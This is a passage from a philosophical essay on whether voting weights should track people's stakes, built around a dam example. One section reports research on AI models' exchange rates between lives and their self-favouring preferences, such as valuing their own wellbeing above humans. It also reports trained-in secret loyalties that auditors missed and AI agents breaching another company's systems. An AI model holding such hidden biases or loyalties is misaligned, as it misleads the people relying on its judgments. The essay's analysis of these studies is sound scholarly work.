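This has limited relevance to the valley. A judge with the last word rules on her own opinion, but she doesn't get cheaper electricity by doing so, and Locke was worried about gains of that sort. Vermeule's other kind of unavoidable violation is more troubling. An impartial body may be possible, but the people with the power to create it have strong reasons not to. Many reformers want independent commissions to draw electoral districts, but politicians have to set the commissions up, and they can choose members whose intentions they already know and dismiss members who disappoint them. In 2011 Arizona's governor and state senate removed the chair of such a commission, but the state's supreme court soon reinstated her.

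Sometimes everyone who could judge a case has an interest in it. According to *The Rule of Necessity* (Bayer 2007), US courts let judges hear such a case if virtually every available judge would have the same disqualifying interest and nobody could hear it otherwise. The valley doesn't need this rule, because most of the world has no stake in its dam. A decision about the climate might need it. But if everyone is affected in different directions, the panel can at least include people from each side. That isn't possible when judges rule on judges' pay, because they all have the same interest.

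Vermeule concludes that it's never enough to complain that someone is judging her own case. We should also ask whether anyone else could judge it, and what we would lose if they did. An outsider could set the valley's weights, but she might not know that the shrine exists.

### The ideal observer

Some philosophers define the right answer as the one an ideal observer would give. In Roderick Firth's 1952 version, this observer knows all the relevant facts, can vividly imagine everyone's experience, and has no personal interests or passions. Harsanyi's version is easier to calculate with. His impartial observer imagines having an equal chance of being each person the decision affects.

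In the valley, she would have a 60% chance of gaining 1 unit from the dam and a 40% chance of losing 3. On average she would lose 0.6 units, so she would reject it. But if a downstream loss is really 1.2 units, she would gain 0.12 and would accept it. She can't determine which figure is right just by being impartial. An upstream resident who believes the lower figure will imagine an observer who believes it too.

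The ideal observer is useful as a standard. Residents can ask a real assessor whether she would defend her figures if she might turn out to be a fisherman. But no real person could be the ideal observer, and anyone who offers to say what the observer would think is claiming to be a neutral assessor herself.

### Experts

A hydrologist can estimate how far the river would fall, and a fisheries officer can estimate how much smaller the catch would be. Neither can work out from these estimates how many dollars off an electricity bill would make up for a lost day's fishing. An expert who turns these effects into voting weights has to choose a common unit for comparing them, and her training doesn't make her a better judge of that than the residents are.

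Expert bodies often avoid such choices. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of research on AI risks, was chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and had an advisory panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. The panel gave only technical feedback, and neither it nor the report endorses any particular policy. This is a sensible way to get rival governments to collaborate on a document, but an assessor can't avoid the contested choice because her job is to make it.

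Protecting experts from politicians doesn't remove the experts' own values either. Vermeule recalls how the legal scholar James Landis defended US regulatory agencies in 1938 against the charge that they judged their own cases. Landis argued that judges, whose posts are secure, tended to impose opinions from an earlier era. An assessor with a job for life might likewise keep counting whatever seemed important when she started.

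### Panels chosen by lot

Choosing assessors by lot avoids the problem of who appoints them, because nobody on the panel owes her place to a party. *Affectedness-Proportional Multi-Criteria Participatory Decision-Making*, a proposal to the European Consortium for Political Research, an association of political scientists, combines such panels with weighted voting in four steps:

1. A panel of experts and randomly selected citizens draws up a list of interests that public decisions can affect.
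2. For each decision, a panel of randomly selected citizens discusses which of these interests it would affect, and the system expresses the answer in numbers.
3. Everyone fills in a confidential profile, which combines facts such as age, health and family status with the person's own values and preferences.
4. Software uses the panel's numbers and the profiles to calculate each citizen's voting weight.

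The weights would apply only to executive decisions. Citizens would keep equal votes on legislation, because people tend to see equal votes as a sign of equal moral worth. Only members of the community would vote, although the proposal aims to take account of outsiders' interests too.

| Step | What it could settle in the valley | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| List of interests | Whether losing the shrine can count at all | The first panel, and whoever picks its experts |
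| Effects of the decision | How badly the dam would harm fishing | The second panel, and whoever runs the draw and briefs the members |
| Personal profiles | How much fishing matters to each resident | Each resident, and whoever writes the questions |
| Calculation | How many votes a given loss is worth | Whoever writes the formula |

Suppose the formula multiplies the size of each effect by the importance a resident gives it, then adds the results. The second panel scores the dam's effect as 2 on electricity bills, 3 on fishing and 3 on sacred places. Upstream residents care only about bills, with an importance of 5, so each has a weight of 10. Downstream residents give fishing an importance of 4 and sacred places 6, so each has a weight of 12 plus 18, or 30. The dam loses by 1,200 to 600. If the first panel had left sacred places off its list, each downstream resident's weight would be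 12 and the dam would pass by 600 to 480.

The first panel might therefore decide the dam's fate years before anyone proposed it. This has some advantage, since people who don't know about a dam can't tailor their list to it. The profiles are a weaker point because they reward exaggeration, and making everyone's ratings add up to the same total would bring back the problems of equal budgets.

The second panel does know about the dam. If the organisers draw ten residents by lot, in proportion to where people live, six will come from upstream and four from downstream. If they all side with their neighbours and decide by majority, the panel will reproduce the equal vote it was supposed to improve on. Discussion might change some minds, but although choosing members by lot makes them independent, they still have a stake in the outcome. The organisers could draw the panel from another valley,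 whose residents would know less about the shrine. Or they could take five people from each side, but that already assumes something about how much each side should count.

### A scientific panel at the United Nations

When a decision affects people in many countries, an international body may seem a natural choice of outside assessor. The UN General Assembly created one such body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025 to publish an annual report that summarises and analyses existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. This task is much less contentious than measuring people's stakes or setting their votes, but governments still found grounds to object in the panel's first year.

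The Secretary-General recommends the members and the General Assembly appoints them. Guterres said in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that the 40 members came from more than 2,600 candidates, after a review by two UN agencies and a UN office. They serve for three years in a personal capacity. The UN describes them as independent of any government, company or institution.

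The Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. Euronews (2026) reported that Russia, China and European countries allied with the United States voted in favour. According to the UN's account of the meeting, the US representative called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* lists two members from the United States, but including them couldn't resolve an objection to the UN having such a panel at all.

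Ukraine supported the panel but objected to Russia's nominee. Its representative said the nominee had close links with Russian institutions and helped to manage a leading state-owned bank. In September 2026, Ahmed reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (2026) that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic. Four days earlier, the panel had released its first thematic brief, which assessed how AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI had breached another company's systems. The UN Scientific Panel on AI announced the brief in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026).

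Better vetting could address Ukraine's complaint about independence and Ahmed's about having something to gain, but not the American complaint, which, like Kant's argument, was about authority. It also matters that the United States is the one objecting. The Next Web's *UN's first global AI science panel warns the window to govern* (2026) reports the panel's own finding that the country controls about three-quarters of the computing power behind the world's leading AI systems.

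Giving governments a part in appointments creates a further difficulty. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* argues that scientists need freedom from political influence to be credible, while governments need assessments that fit political realities. This tension would be greater for an assessor of stakes than for a panel that summarises research. If governments had more say in choosing her, they would accept her authority more readily, but people would trust her independence less. Her authority would also rest on a body in which Paraguay and China have one vote each, however unequal their populations or stakes.

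### How AI models trade off lives

An AI model owns no house in the valley, and it could read a thousand residents' accounts of their losses as easily as ten. It may still not be the disinterested outsider the residents need, because its values could affect its judgment. Researchers have tried to measure those values.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether the preferences of 23 language models were consistent. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. They gave each model two at a time, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and allowed only the answers A and B. They asked in both orders, because the order can affect the answer. Then they gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², and chose the values that best fitted the formula

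P(x chosen over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))).

Φ turns the difference into a probability. It gives 50% when two outcomes have equal averages and about 84% when the difference is 1 after the division. The formula fitted larger models better. The largest models' choices formed a cycle (A over B, B over C, C over A) in less than 1% of the sampled triples.

To compare lives, the researchers varied the number of people, N, from each country, and fitted a curve

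U(N) = a ln N + b

for each one. Two numbers of lives count as equal when their curves reach the same height. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, about ten American lives were equal to one Japanese life. American lives also came out well below Chinese lives, and Chinese lives below Pakistani ones. An assessor with such a scale would be useless in the valley, where a factor of two decides the result.

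The size of these ratios depends heavily on the method. If two curves have the same slope a, the ratio between lives is e^((b₁ − b₂)/a), so halving the gap between the b's would turn a ratio of 10 into about 3.2. The curve also adds as much value for going from 100 lives to 200 as for going from 1 to 2. That may describe the models' answers well, but voting weights are supposed to add up each person's stake, and on this curve the two-hundredth person adds very little.

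### Changing the question

A critic who reran the lives test with the study's code found that, in GPT-4o's answers, 6.2 American lives were worth one Japanese life. The original options mentioned only the people who would be saved. When each option also mentioned the people who would die, the ratio fell to 1.7. The critic suspected that the models had been choosing the more welcome news rather than whom to save. Mazeika replied that the questions were meant to compare states of the world rather than mutually exclusive choices. He also said that letting models reason before they answered brought the ratios much closer to one.

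Reasoning doesn't make the exchange rates stable, though. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, reason before choosing between outcomes from a set of 50. The models chose while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no other task. The overall order of the outcomes barely changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between settings. But for the median pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across the five settings was 2.47 times the lowest, and for Claude Sonnet 4.6 it was 3.68 times. On average, the order of outcomes changed most within the category of human life.

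Suppose a model weighted one downstream loss as equal to 3 upstream gains in one setting. If the rate were 2.47 times lower in another setting, the same loss would equal about 1.2 gains, and the dam would pass. The residents can't avoid this dependence on the setting by asking the question without a task. Trhlik and colleagues found that the bare question gave some of the most unusual rankings, second only to the Reddit post.

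Tests of models released after GPT-4o also found large differences. AIGazine's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 Sparks Ethical Concerns Over Unequal Moral Weighting Across Countries* repeats figures from a pseudonymous researcher, Arctotherium. In that test, one Nigerian life was worth 10.8 British lives to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and one American life was worth 0.59 British lives. Among the models Arctotherium tested, only Grok 4 Fast, from Elon Musk's company xAI, came close to valuing people equally across race and sex. These tests used a method similar to the original, so the same doubts about the size of the ratios apply.

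The Center for AI Safety's *AI Values Dashboard* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2026) reports clear differences in which people, companies and countries more recent models favour. For countries, the researchers asked GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro which country's growing influence they would welcome more, and which country they trusted more to be a force for good. The researchers then ranked the countries using the same mathematics that ranks chess players. A low rank should worry a country's citizens if the model is going to assess their stakes, but it doesn't measure how much weight the model would give their losses.

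None of these experiments asked a model to do an assessor's task, which is to estimate what particular people stand to lose. A model that had read the engineers' report and questioned every resident might do much better. The experiments do show that a model that answers consistently in one setting may use different exchange rates in another.

### Who controls the model

Whoever trains a model can change its values. Mazeika and colleagues retrained a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, in which a language model played the members using profiles from US census data. The retrained model's agreement with the assembly rose from 73.2% to 90.6% on choices held back for testing. A fairer assembly might produce a fairer assessor, but the same training could make a model match the upstream residents' preferences instead.

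The owner's influence can also be hard to notice. *Five Things* (2026), a newsletter, recalls that in July 2025 Grok was found to consult Musk's stated views before answering politically sensitive questions, behavior xAI called unintended. It also describes how Lamerton and Roger trained models to have narrow secret loyalties that outside auditors missed, even when they knew roughly what to look for. A company could also replace the model between the assessment and an appeal, and then nobody could check the original figures.

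Using several companies' models would help protect against interference by any one company. But the models might still have similar values, since Mazeika and colleagues found that models' preferences became more alike as the models got larger. They suspect this is because companies train on overlapping data.

A model may also have something to gain. GPT-4o's answers put its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing a death in six of seven world regions when it was writing a school essay, but not when it was asked the question on its own. These results may depend heavily on wording. Even so, a model seems less suited to assessing stakes in a decision about AI than in a decision about a dam.

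Models have one advantage over human assessors because people can run them again. The residents could swap the words "upstream" and "downstream", leave every fact about gains and losses the same, and see whether the figures changed. Nobody can do this with a judge, who would remember the first version. If the figures stayed the same, the residents would know that the labels had not affected them, but the model might still be measuring stakes in dollars when it should use meals.

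### Public methods, appeals and shared appointments

Perhaps the residents don't need perfect neutrality. They could accept an assessor who publishes her methods, whose figures either side can appeal, and whom neither side appoints alone. This is the best reply to the failure of all these candidates. Vermeule argues that designers of institutions should look for the best precautions overall, not the greatest protection against bias. The vote on the dam also leaves some room for error.

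Shared appointment can work like commercial arbitration. Each side names one assessor, those two choose a third as chair, and the valley uses the middle of their three estimates. Suppose the upstream assessor puts a downstream loss at 1 unit, the chair puts it at 2, and the downstream assessor puts it at 5. The middle estimate is 2, so the dam still loses. If the downstream assessor exaggerates and says 50, the middle estimate is still 2, whereas the average would jump from about 2.7 to about 17.7. The result differs from the chair's estimate only if both partisan estimates fall on the same side of it. This removes most of the reward for exaggerating, but it leaves the decision largely to the chair.

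Appeals are good at correcting mistakes of fact. If the assessor counted 20 days of fishing a year and a family can prove that it fishes for 200, a second body can change the figure, much as a bankruptcy judge can revise a disputed claim. Arizona's commission chair got her job back because a court could hear her case. An appeal helps much less when a resident accepts the facts but thinks the assessor counted the wrong thing. The appeal body would also have to choose what to count, and after the last appeal the loser would have only that body's word that it had chosen correctly.

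Publishing the methods helps with this disagreement, though it doesn't end it. If the assessor lists each loss separately and shows how she converted it into votes, residents can redo the calculation with their own values. They may find that the result stays the same, or that it depends on how much they value the shrine. When the General Assembly appointed the UN's AI panel, the British representative similarly urged its members to agree on and publish procedures for using evidence and handling differences of opinion. But voting weights depend on private facts about people's health, income and beliefs. If these stay confidential, as in the citizen-panel proposal, a resident can check the formula and her own weight but not her neighbour's.

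An imperfect assessor could also do a less demanding job. Fung and Gray describe using the all-affected principle more modestly, as an early warning that people with important interests at risk have no influence. They also mention rules that require decision makers to review how their decisions affect people, which give those people some indirect influence without a vote. An assessor whose figures only triggered a public hearing could be wrong by a factor of two and do little harm. But the downstream residents might reasonably feel that a hearing is a poor substitute for the votes that would stop the dam.

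If the residents want weighted votes, they still have to agree on who chairs the assessment. If each side can reject the other's choice, the assessment may never start. If an outside court appoints the chair, the side that dislikes how she measures stakes can ask why her opinion should give some people three votes when everyone could have one.

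## Do equal votes avoid the problem?

If every resident gets one vote, nobody has to run an assessment or put figures on fishing and electricity, and anyone can check the count. But in the valley, the dam then passes by 60 to 40, which is the worse result if the downstream loss really is 3 units. So a defender of equal votes can't rely on outcomes there, and has to explain why equal votes are fair among people who can't agree on which outcome is better.

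### Equality that everyone can see

The philosopher Thomas Christiano defends such an argument in *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality* (2011) and *Democracy, Public Equality and the Modern State* (2015). It goes roughly like this:

1. A state exists to establish justice, and justice requires it to advance everyone's interests equally.
2. People disagree about what justice requires and how to live, and their interests conflict.
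3. Everyone's judgment about these things is biased, because everyone's experience is limited.
4. Each person therefore has an interest in correcting for other people's biases, in feeling at home in her society, and in having others recognise her as an equal.
5. To respect these interests, a society must treat people as equals in a way that all of them can see.
6. When people disagree about which law would treat them equally, no law can do this visibly by itself, but an equal say in choosing the law can.
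7. An equal say is fair when people have roughly equal stakes in the whole range of decisions they make together.

The third step applies even if everyone is honest. A downstream fisherman knows how an empty net affects his family, and an upstream shopkeeper knows how an electricity bill affects hers. Each will probably treat the loss they understand better as more serious. If either set the weights for both, the other would have good reason to think the weights reflected this.

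Even an assessor who got every figure right would face this objection. The philosopher Richard Arneson argued that an autocrat would publicly treat people as equals simply by bringing about just results. Christiano replies that, since people disagree and are biased, those without power would have reason to believe that nobody had taken proper account of their interests. He makes a similar argument against giving more competent people extra votes. Any standard of competence would be partisan, so people with fewer votes could reasonably conclude that their interests counted for less.

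He doesn't make this last point about stakes, but it seems to apply to them too. If an upstream resident believes that the downstream loss is 1 unit and sees each downstream neighbour cast three votes, she can't see that she is being treated as an equal, only that the votes reflect someone else's opinion about how much the fish matter.

### Roughly equal stakes

The last step in the argument brings Christiano surprisingly close to Brighouse and Fleurbaey. In *Replies to David Alvarez, David Lefkowitz, and Michael Blake* (2016), he says that equal votes seem inappropriate in global decisions, where states' stakes differ greatly, "since power ought to be proportionate to stakes." Both sides think equal stakes call for equal votes and very unequal stakes don't. They disagree mainly about how often citizens' stakes are unequal enough to matter. Christiano's argument also gives people a reason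 to distrust anyone who claims to know how often that happens.

But someone has to judge that stakes are roughly equal before the argument supports equal votes. Christiano's clearest case is what he calls a common world, a society in which nearly all of each person's fundamental interests are connected with nearly all of everyone else's. Citizens of a modern state share laws, courts, schools and public services. Christiano thinks many states come close to being common worlds, with 80 to 90% of their people fitting the description, though he admits the boundaries are fuzzy.

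People's interests can be connected without being equally large, but some of the differences even out over time. Suppose each person's stake in each decision is either 1 or 3, with equal chances, and doesn't depend on her stakes in other decisions. In any single decision, her stake is 50% above or below the average of 2. Over 100 decisions, her total will typically be within about 5% of the average. But if the same 40 people have a stake of 3 every time and everyone else has a stake of 1, each of the 40 will have a total three times as large as anyone else's. Claiming that stakes are roughly equal in the long run therefore means claiming that high stakes shift from person to person often enough. That is also a judgment about stakes, though a much coarser one than an assessor has to make.

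Equal totals also don't guarantee that equal votes will work well on each issue. In Angell and Huseby's example of three people and three issues, each person has stakes of 5, 1 and 1, which add up to 7, so Christiano's condition holds exactly. With equal votes, all three proposals fail, though everyone would have been 3 units better off if all three had passed.

Bargaining can help. If A and B support each other's proposals, both proposals pass and A and B each gain 4 units overall, although C loses 2. Christiano thinks treating people as equals requires equal resources for bargaining as well as equal votes. His principles may even allow weighted votes in this case. He accepts representative government, which gives some people more power than others, because he thinks even the least powerful citizens have more control under it than under direct democracy. Weights would similarly give each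 of the three people more control over what matters most to her. If all three agreed about the stakes, they could start with one vote each and adopt the weights unanimously.

Agreement is less likely in the valley, where the 60 upstream residents could win every vote by voting together. Christiano calls a group that never or almost never gets its way a persistent minority, and thinks its existence weakens a democracy's authority. He suggests giving such a group partial self-government or strong rights of consultation. He also holds that a democratic decision loses its authority if it clearly violates basic liberal rights or the right to an economic minimum.

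These limits protect some of the people with the most to lose without assigning a number to anyone's stake. If the dam would leave fishing families destitute, a majority vote wouldn't be enough to approve it. But the limits wouldn't help families who would lose 3 units and stay above the minimum. Nor would they help a group that won half of its votes, all on trivial matters, but lost every vote about its homes, because its record would look fair to anyone who didn't consider what was at stake in each vote.

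### Does a small stake insult anyone?

People may also value an equal vote for what it expresses about them, so the proposal for citizen panels kept equal votes on legislation. Li (2022) argues that equal moral standing is an important reason for equal votes, and that egalitarian theories of justice that reject equal votes on principle are implausible.

Marmor (2005), in *Authority, Equality and Democracy*, bases the case for equal votes on respect for autonomy. He grants that some people often deserve more respect than others, as a conscientious colleague does compared with a lazy one. But he argues that people deserve respect in a particular capacity, and in politics they deserve it as citizens. Citizens should have equal rights, including a right to conditions in which they can shape their own lives. Making better use of a right, or caring more about it, doesn't normally entitle someone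 to more of it.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey also appeal to equal respect and share part of the worry about status. They define moral competence as the ability to recognise and promote one's own and other people's interests. In their view, power should depend on this competence only where the public can measure it in a defensible way, because a low public rating would seriously hurt most ordinary people. They accept age as a measure for children, since most children develop at a similar pace and waiting to grow up carries no stigma. Above a threshold of competence, they would count everyone as equally competent.

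Being told that you have a low stake seems much less insulting than being told that you have low competence. Someone who hears that she is a poor judge of right and wrong will apply that verdict to every other part of her life. An upstream shopkeeper who gets one vote on the dam learns only that the dam would change her life less than a fisherman's, and she may get more votes than he does on the next issue. Few people feel demeaned by having no vote on another town's street lights.

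But a low weight can mean either that a decision would hardly change someone's life, or that it would change her life a lot but what she would lose isn't worth much. An assessor who gives a downstream resident one vote because the shrine is far from her house is making a claim about distance, which the resident can correct. If the assessor does it because he thinks shrines are unimportant, he is judging what the resident lives for, and that could easily hurt her as much as a low mark for competence.

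High weights could hurt people too. Brighouse and Fleurbaey's formula allows extra votes for people who are badly off. A family that got them might welcome the influence but dislike an official announcement that its life was going badly. Keeping the weights secret would spare the family, but then nobody could check them.

Kolodny and the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson think that unequal voting weights would create unequal relations among members of a democratic community. But *Differential Voting Weights and Relational Egalitarianism* argues that people with different weights can still relate as equals, and that unequal weights are sometimes more just than equal ones. This seems right for a group whose weights change from one decision to the next for reasons its members understand, but it is harder to believe when the same families always have the fewest votes.

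So the argument from status counts against some kinds of weighting much more than others. It is a good reason for equal votes in a general election, which decides many things at once and marks out who belongs, but a weaker reason for equal votes in a vote about a single dam.

### One vote for members and none for everyone else

Brighouse and Fleurbaey point out that every election in the world has used unequal weights, because a country that gives each voter one vote gives everyone outside the electorate zero. Someone chose who would get a vote, and asking who was entitled to make that choice leads back to the regress over membership.

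Marmor bases equal votes on citizenship, but he means citizenship in a moral sense and doubts that legal citizens should have a different status from other residents. A reader could accept everything he says about equality and still not know whether a foreign worker should vote in the country where she has lived for ten years.

Christiano starts from a community that already exists. He doesn't think its arbitrary origins are a basic problem for democracy, since people who now live under the same institutions have roughly equal stakes in them. The philosopher Cindy Holder objected that states made some communities by force, as in the conquest of indigenous peoples in the Americas. Christiano agrees that conquest violates public equality and that serious injustice at a community's origins can matter. But if a state's past actions helped create the connections that now justify equal votes, those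 votes can't show that the state was right to draw its borders where it did.

Suppose a national border ran across the valley and the downstream residents lived on the far side. With one vote for each member, the dam would pass by 60 to 0, even if each person downstream stood to lose 300 units instead of 3. Giving everyone in the valley an equal vote wouldn't protect the downstream residents either, but it would make the dam easier to defeat. They would need to add only 11 upstream votes to their own 40, rather than persuade 31 people to vote against cheaper electricity for the sake of foreigners.

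Votes may also change how much those people care. Christiano suggests that citizens care about distant fellow citizens partly because democracy forces them to deal with one another. If he is right, excluded people lose their votes and some of the sympathy that might have made up for that loss.

Giving everyone in the world an equal vote isn't fair if fairness requires roughly equal stakes. *Global Democracy*, a 2019 textbook case study from Oxford University Press, considers an assembly with one representative for every million people, or about 6,500 in all. It objects that people depend on international decisions to very different degrees. In some societies only 10–15% of the economy is tied to world trade, while in others 60–70% is. Regional blocs might also leave some peoples permanently outvoted, although groups that are minorities at home might find allies abroad.

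Long-run averages don't help foreigners whom another country's decisions affect only occasionally. Suppose a parliament makes 100 decisions, and a typical citizen has 2 units at stake in each. A woman across the border has 3 units at stake in one of these decisions and nothing in the rest. Her total is 3 and the citizen's is 200, so an equal say in everything would give her far too much power. But if she had no say at all, she couldn't vote on the one decision in which she has more at stake than most of the people voting.

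Giving her one vote on that single decision would be better than either. Someone would have to identify the decision, but that is easier than setting weights because it needs only a yes or a no. *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle* similarly uses people's essential interests to identify groups that democracies should include. Deciding which interests are essential is contentious, but people may agree that homes and drinking water qualify even if they can't agree on how to compare them.

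Bengtson and Nielsen (2025), in *Having enough of a say*, distinguish the view that everyone should have an equal say from the view that everyone should have enough of a say. The second view may suit outsiders better, since it doesn't require their influence to match a citizen's. But deciding how much is enough would still require a judgment about their stakes.

Christiano would give foreigners a say through their governments. Canadians, for example, can influence what happens in the United States when a Canadian government that represents them negotiates with the American one. He thinks states should generally be free to refuse an agreement for good reasons, as long as they propose a workable alternative. This freedom could protect people well when a neighbouring country needs their government's consent, but much less when that country can act without it, for example by building a dam.

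The negotiations would also have to be fair, which Christiano says implies something like equal bargaining power between states, or power in proportion to their populations and major stakes. He admits that actual bargaining power often depends on wealth. So negotiations between countries would require measuring stakes, which equal votes were meant to avoid within a country.

### Who has to make the case for unequal votes

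Equal votes are probably the better default once the membership is agreed. Like equal budgets, they require no private information and nobody to assess each person's stake. If nobody may propose unequal votes, majority rule can also survive a vote on whether to keep it, under some conditions. Where stakes differ only modestly, an assessor might well do no better than equal votes.

So it seems reasonable to ask people who want weights to show that stakes are clearly unequal on every measure the two sides seriously defend, and that the group's other decisions don't offset the difference. The renters in the housing example could probably show this. The downstream residents might not be able to, because people could reasonably disagree about stakes by a factor of 3. The dam would then go ahead, even if the original figures were right. Anyone who accepts equal votes as the default must accept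 some results like this.

If unequal votes among members need a justification, then excluding people altogether, which gives them a weight of zero, needs one even more. A country can easily justify excluding foreigners from decisions about most of its laws, since most of them have little or nothing at stake in its school timetable or its parking fines. Exclusion is much harder to justify when a decision would destroy the homes of identifiable people across a border.

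Someone must also decide whether a burden of proof has been met. If the valley's residents decided by equal votes, the upstream majority could reject every argument for weighted votes, however good. If a border divided the valley, the upstream country could decide for itself whether its reason for leaving its neighbours out was good enough.

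## Would a dominant AI state's measurement of foreigners' stakes restate its own power?

Suppose the upstream country gives its neighbours votes on the dam in proportion to their stakes, but appoints the assessor itself. If the assessor puts each downstream loss at 1.4 units instead of 3, the dam passes by 60 to 56. The government can still claim that everyone affected had a vote.

A dominant AI state is one whose lead in AI lets it settle matters for people abroad without their consent. For example, its government might decide whether to withdraw a model that foreign hospitals rely on so that its own companies can use the computing power. If it wanted to weight foreigners' votes by their stakes, somebody would have to measure what the patients could lose, and that person would probably work for the state. The weights might then only restate the state's power. A weight restates power if it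 would change with the balance of power even when everyone's gains and losses stayed the same.

### A strong conclusion and a weak one

The worry rests on an argument with three premises:

1. Measuring stakes requires choices about what to count and how to compare it, and reasonable people dispute these choices.
2. A dominant state would make the choices itself, and nobody could overrule it.
3. States make such choices in their own favour.
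4. Therefore, the weights that a dominant state gave foreigners would reflect its power and not their stakes.

The strong version of the conclusion is that foreigners' votes would never change a result the state cared about. The weak version is that their votes would change results only as long as the state allowed it. If the upstream assessor honestly writes down 3 units and her government gives up the dam, the strong version is false. The weak version may still be true, because the government could replace her before the next vote.

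The strong conclusion requires an extreme version of the third premise, in which the state favours itself every time and by enough to reverse the result. In the valley, its assessor would have to understate the downstream loss by half. If the dam would drown people and the true loss were 300 units each, she would have to hide more than 99% of it, and few people would accept that as a measurement. So the more foreigners stand to lose, the harder it is to cheat them by measuring badly, though the state could always stop pretending to measure.

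The weak conclusion needs only the second premise, which is nearly true by the definition of a dominant state. Even if stakes had one undisputed measure, a state that nobody could overrule could ignore it. Disputed choices make things worse because they make bias harder to detect. An outsider who sees a figure of 1.4 can't easily tell whether the assessor favoured her own side or sincerely thinks that fishing matters less than the people downstream believe.

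### Valuing lives in 1995

In 1995 economists working for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, put a value on the deaths that global warming would cause. The journalist Fred Pearce (1995), in *Global row over value of human life*, reported that their values ranged from $1.5 million for a person in the richest countries to $100,000 for one in the poorer developing countries. Lean (1995), in *One Western life is worth 15 in the Third World*, gave the figures in pounds as £940,000 in Europe and North America, £180,000 in the former Soviet Union and £62,500 in developing countries, where most of the deaths would happen.

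The economists based these values on what people would and could pay to be safer. IPCC's *The Use of Average Damages*, part of the panel's next assessment, explains how such a calculation works. If each of 100,000 people would pay $15 to reduce her risk of dying by one in 100,000, together they would pay $1.5 million for a measure that saves one life on average. If each would pay only $1, the total would be $100,000.

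India's environment minister, Kamal Nath, wrote to ministers around the world that the calculations were "absurd and discriminatory". A submission by the Global Commons Institute (GCI), a London pressure group, includes a letter that seems to be his, which also objects that the economists hadn't adjusted the damage for lower prices in poor countries. At a meeting in Geneva that July, delegates from India, China, Brazil, Cuba and other countries vetoed a summary of the work. They wanted the same value for every life, preferably the higher one.

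Some people in rich countries agreed with them. Crispin Tickell, who advised the British prime minister on the environment, called the calculations "ludicrous". But the economist David Pearce, who helped write the chapter, refused to change it and described the dispute as "scientific correctness versus political correctness".

The values mattered because the economists put the damage from a doubling of carbon dioxide at only 1.5–2% of the world economy, less than some estimates of the cost of cutting emissions. David Pearce denied that his work was a case for doing nothing, and said that using an average value for everyone would hardly change the study's overall conclusions. To see why, suppose warming kills 10 people in a rich country and 90 in a poor one.

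| Value of each death | Total damage | Poor country's share |
|---|---|---|
| $1.5 million in the rich country, $100,000 in the poor one | $24 million | 37.5% |
| The average, $240,000, in both | $24 million | 90% |
| $1.5 million in both | $150 million | 90% |

The final, government-approved version of the IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* makes the same point about the actual estimates. Using a single average value for all countries could leave the world total unchanged while greatly increasing developing countries' share of it, and using the rich countries' value would multiply the total several times.

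David Pearce's defence works if the question is whether the total damage exceeds the cost of preventing it, but not if the figures set voting weights, because then only the shares matter. In the example, averaging would raise the poor country's share of the votes from 37.5% to 90%, so a choice that an economist can reasonably treat as minor could decide a weighted vote.

*Seven Recommendations for Pricing Greenhouse Gas Emissions* (Fraas, Graham et al., 2023) still defends using each country's own values, because a country's income affects what it chooses to spend money on. This is sensible advice for a poor country's government deciding between road safety and food. It is much less convincing when somebody else causes the risk. Then it seems fairer to ask how much money people would accept to bear it. The IPCC summary mentions this alternative in a footnote, but few researchers had applied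 it by then.

The case therefore supports the first premise well, since the same deaths could count 15 times as much under one method as under another. It also shows how a measure can restate power without anyone meaning to favour their own country. If a poor country became rich, its citizens' deaths would count for more under the economists' method, even if the same number died.

But nobody was dominant in Geneva, because the panel needed governments to approve its summary and even those with little economic power could block it. They didn't get the higher value they wanted. The approved text says that there is "no consensus" on how to value lives or add them up across countries, and that the value of life has meaning beyond money. The panel's next assessment reports that many analysts thought it unacceptable to use different values for a policy that the international community decides together,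 and gives a world average of about one million euros per life.

### What the United States counted

The United States offers a better test of whether states favour themselves, because its officials have had to estimate the harm that American emissions do abroad. The social cost of carbon is the estimated long-term damage, in dollars, from one more ton of carbon dioxide. Officials use it to judge whether a regulation's benefits justify its costs. Whoever calculates it must decide whose losses to include, as an assessor would, although it gives nobody abroad a vote.

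*Social Cost of Carbon* (2020), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, describes how federal agencies came to put a dollar value on the damage from carbon emissions. In 2008 a federal appeals court ruled that a regulator had acted arbitrarily by putting no value on reduced emissions. Agencies then chose their own figures, from $0 to $159 a ton, some for damage in the United States and some for damage everywhere. From 2010 an interagency group set common figures that counted damage everywhere. The group reasoned that American emissions cause damage around the world and that the United States couldn't solve the problem alone. This departed from general federal guidance, under which agencies focus on effects on US citizens and residents.

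In March 2017 President Trump disbanded the group and told agencies to follow the general guidance. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then counted only damage within the United States. At a 3% discount rate, the cost of a ton emitted in 2020 fell from $50 to $7. The EPA used the same economic models as before, so the fall came from leaving out other countries. It implies that about 86% of the damage happens abroad.

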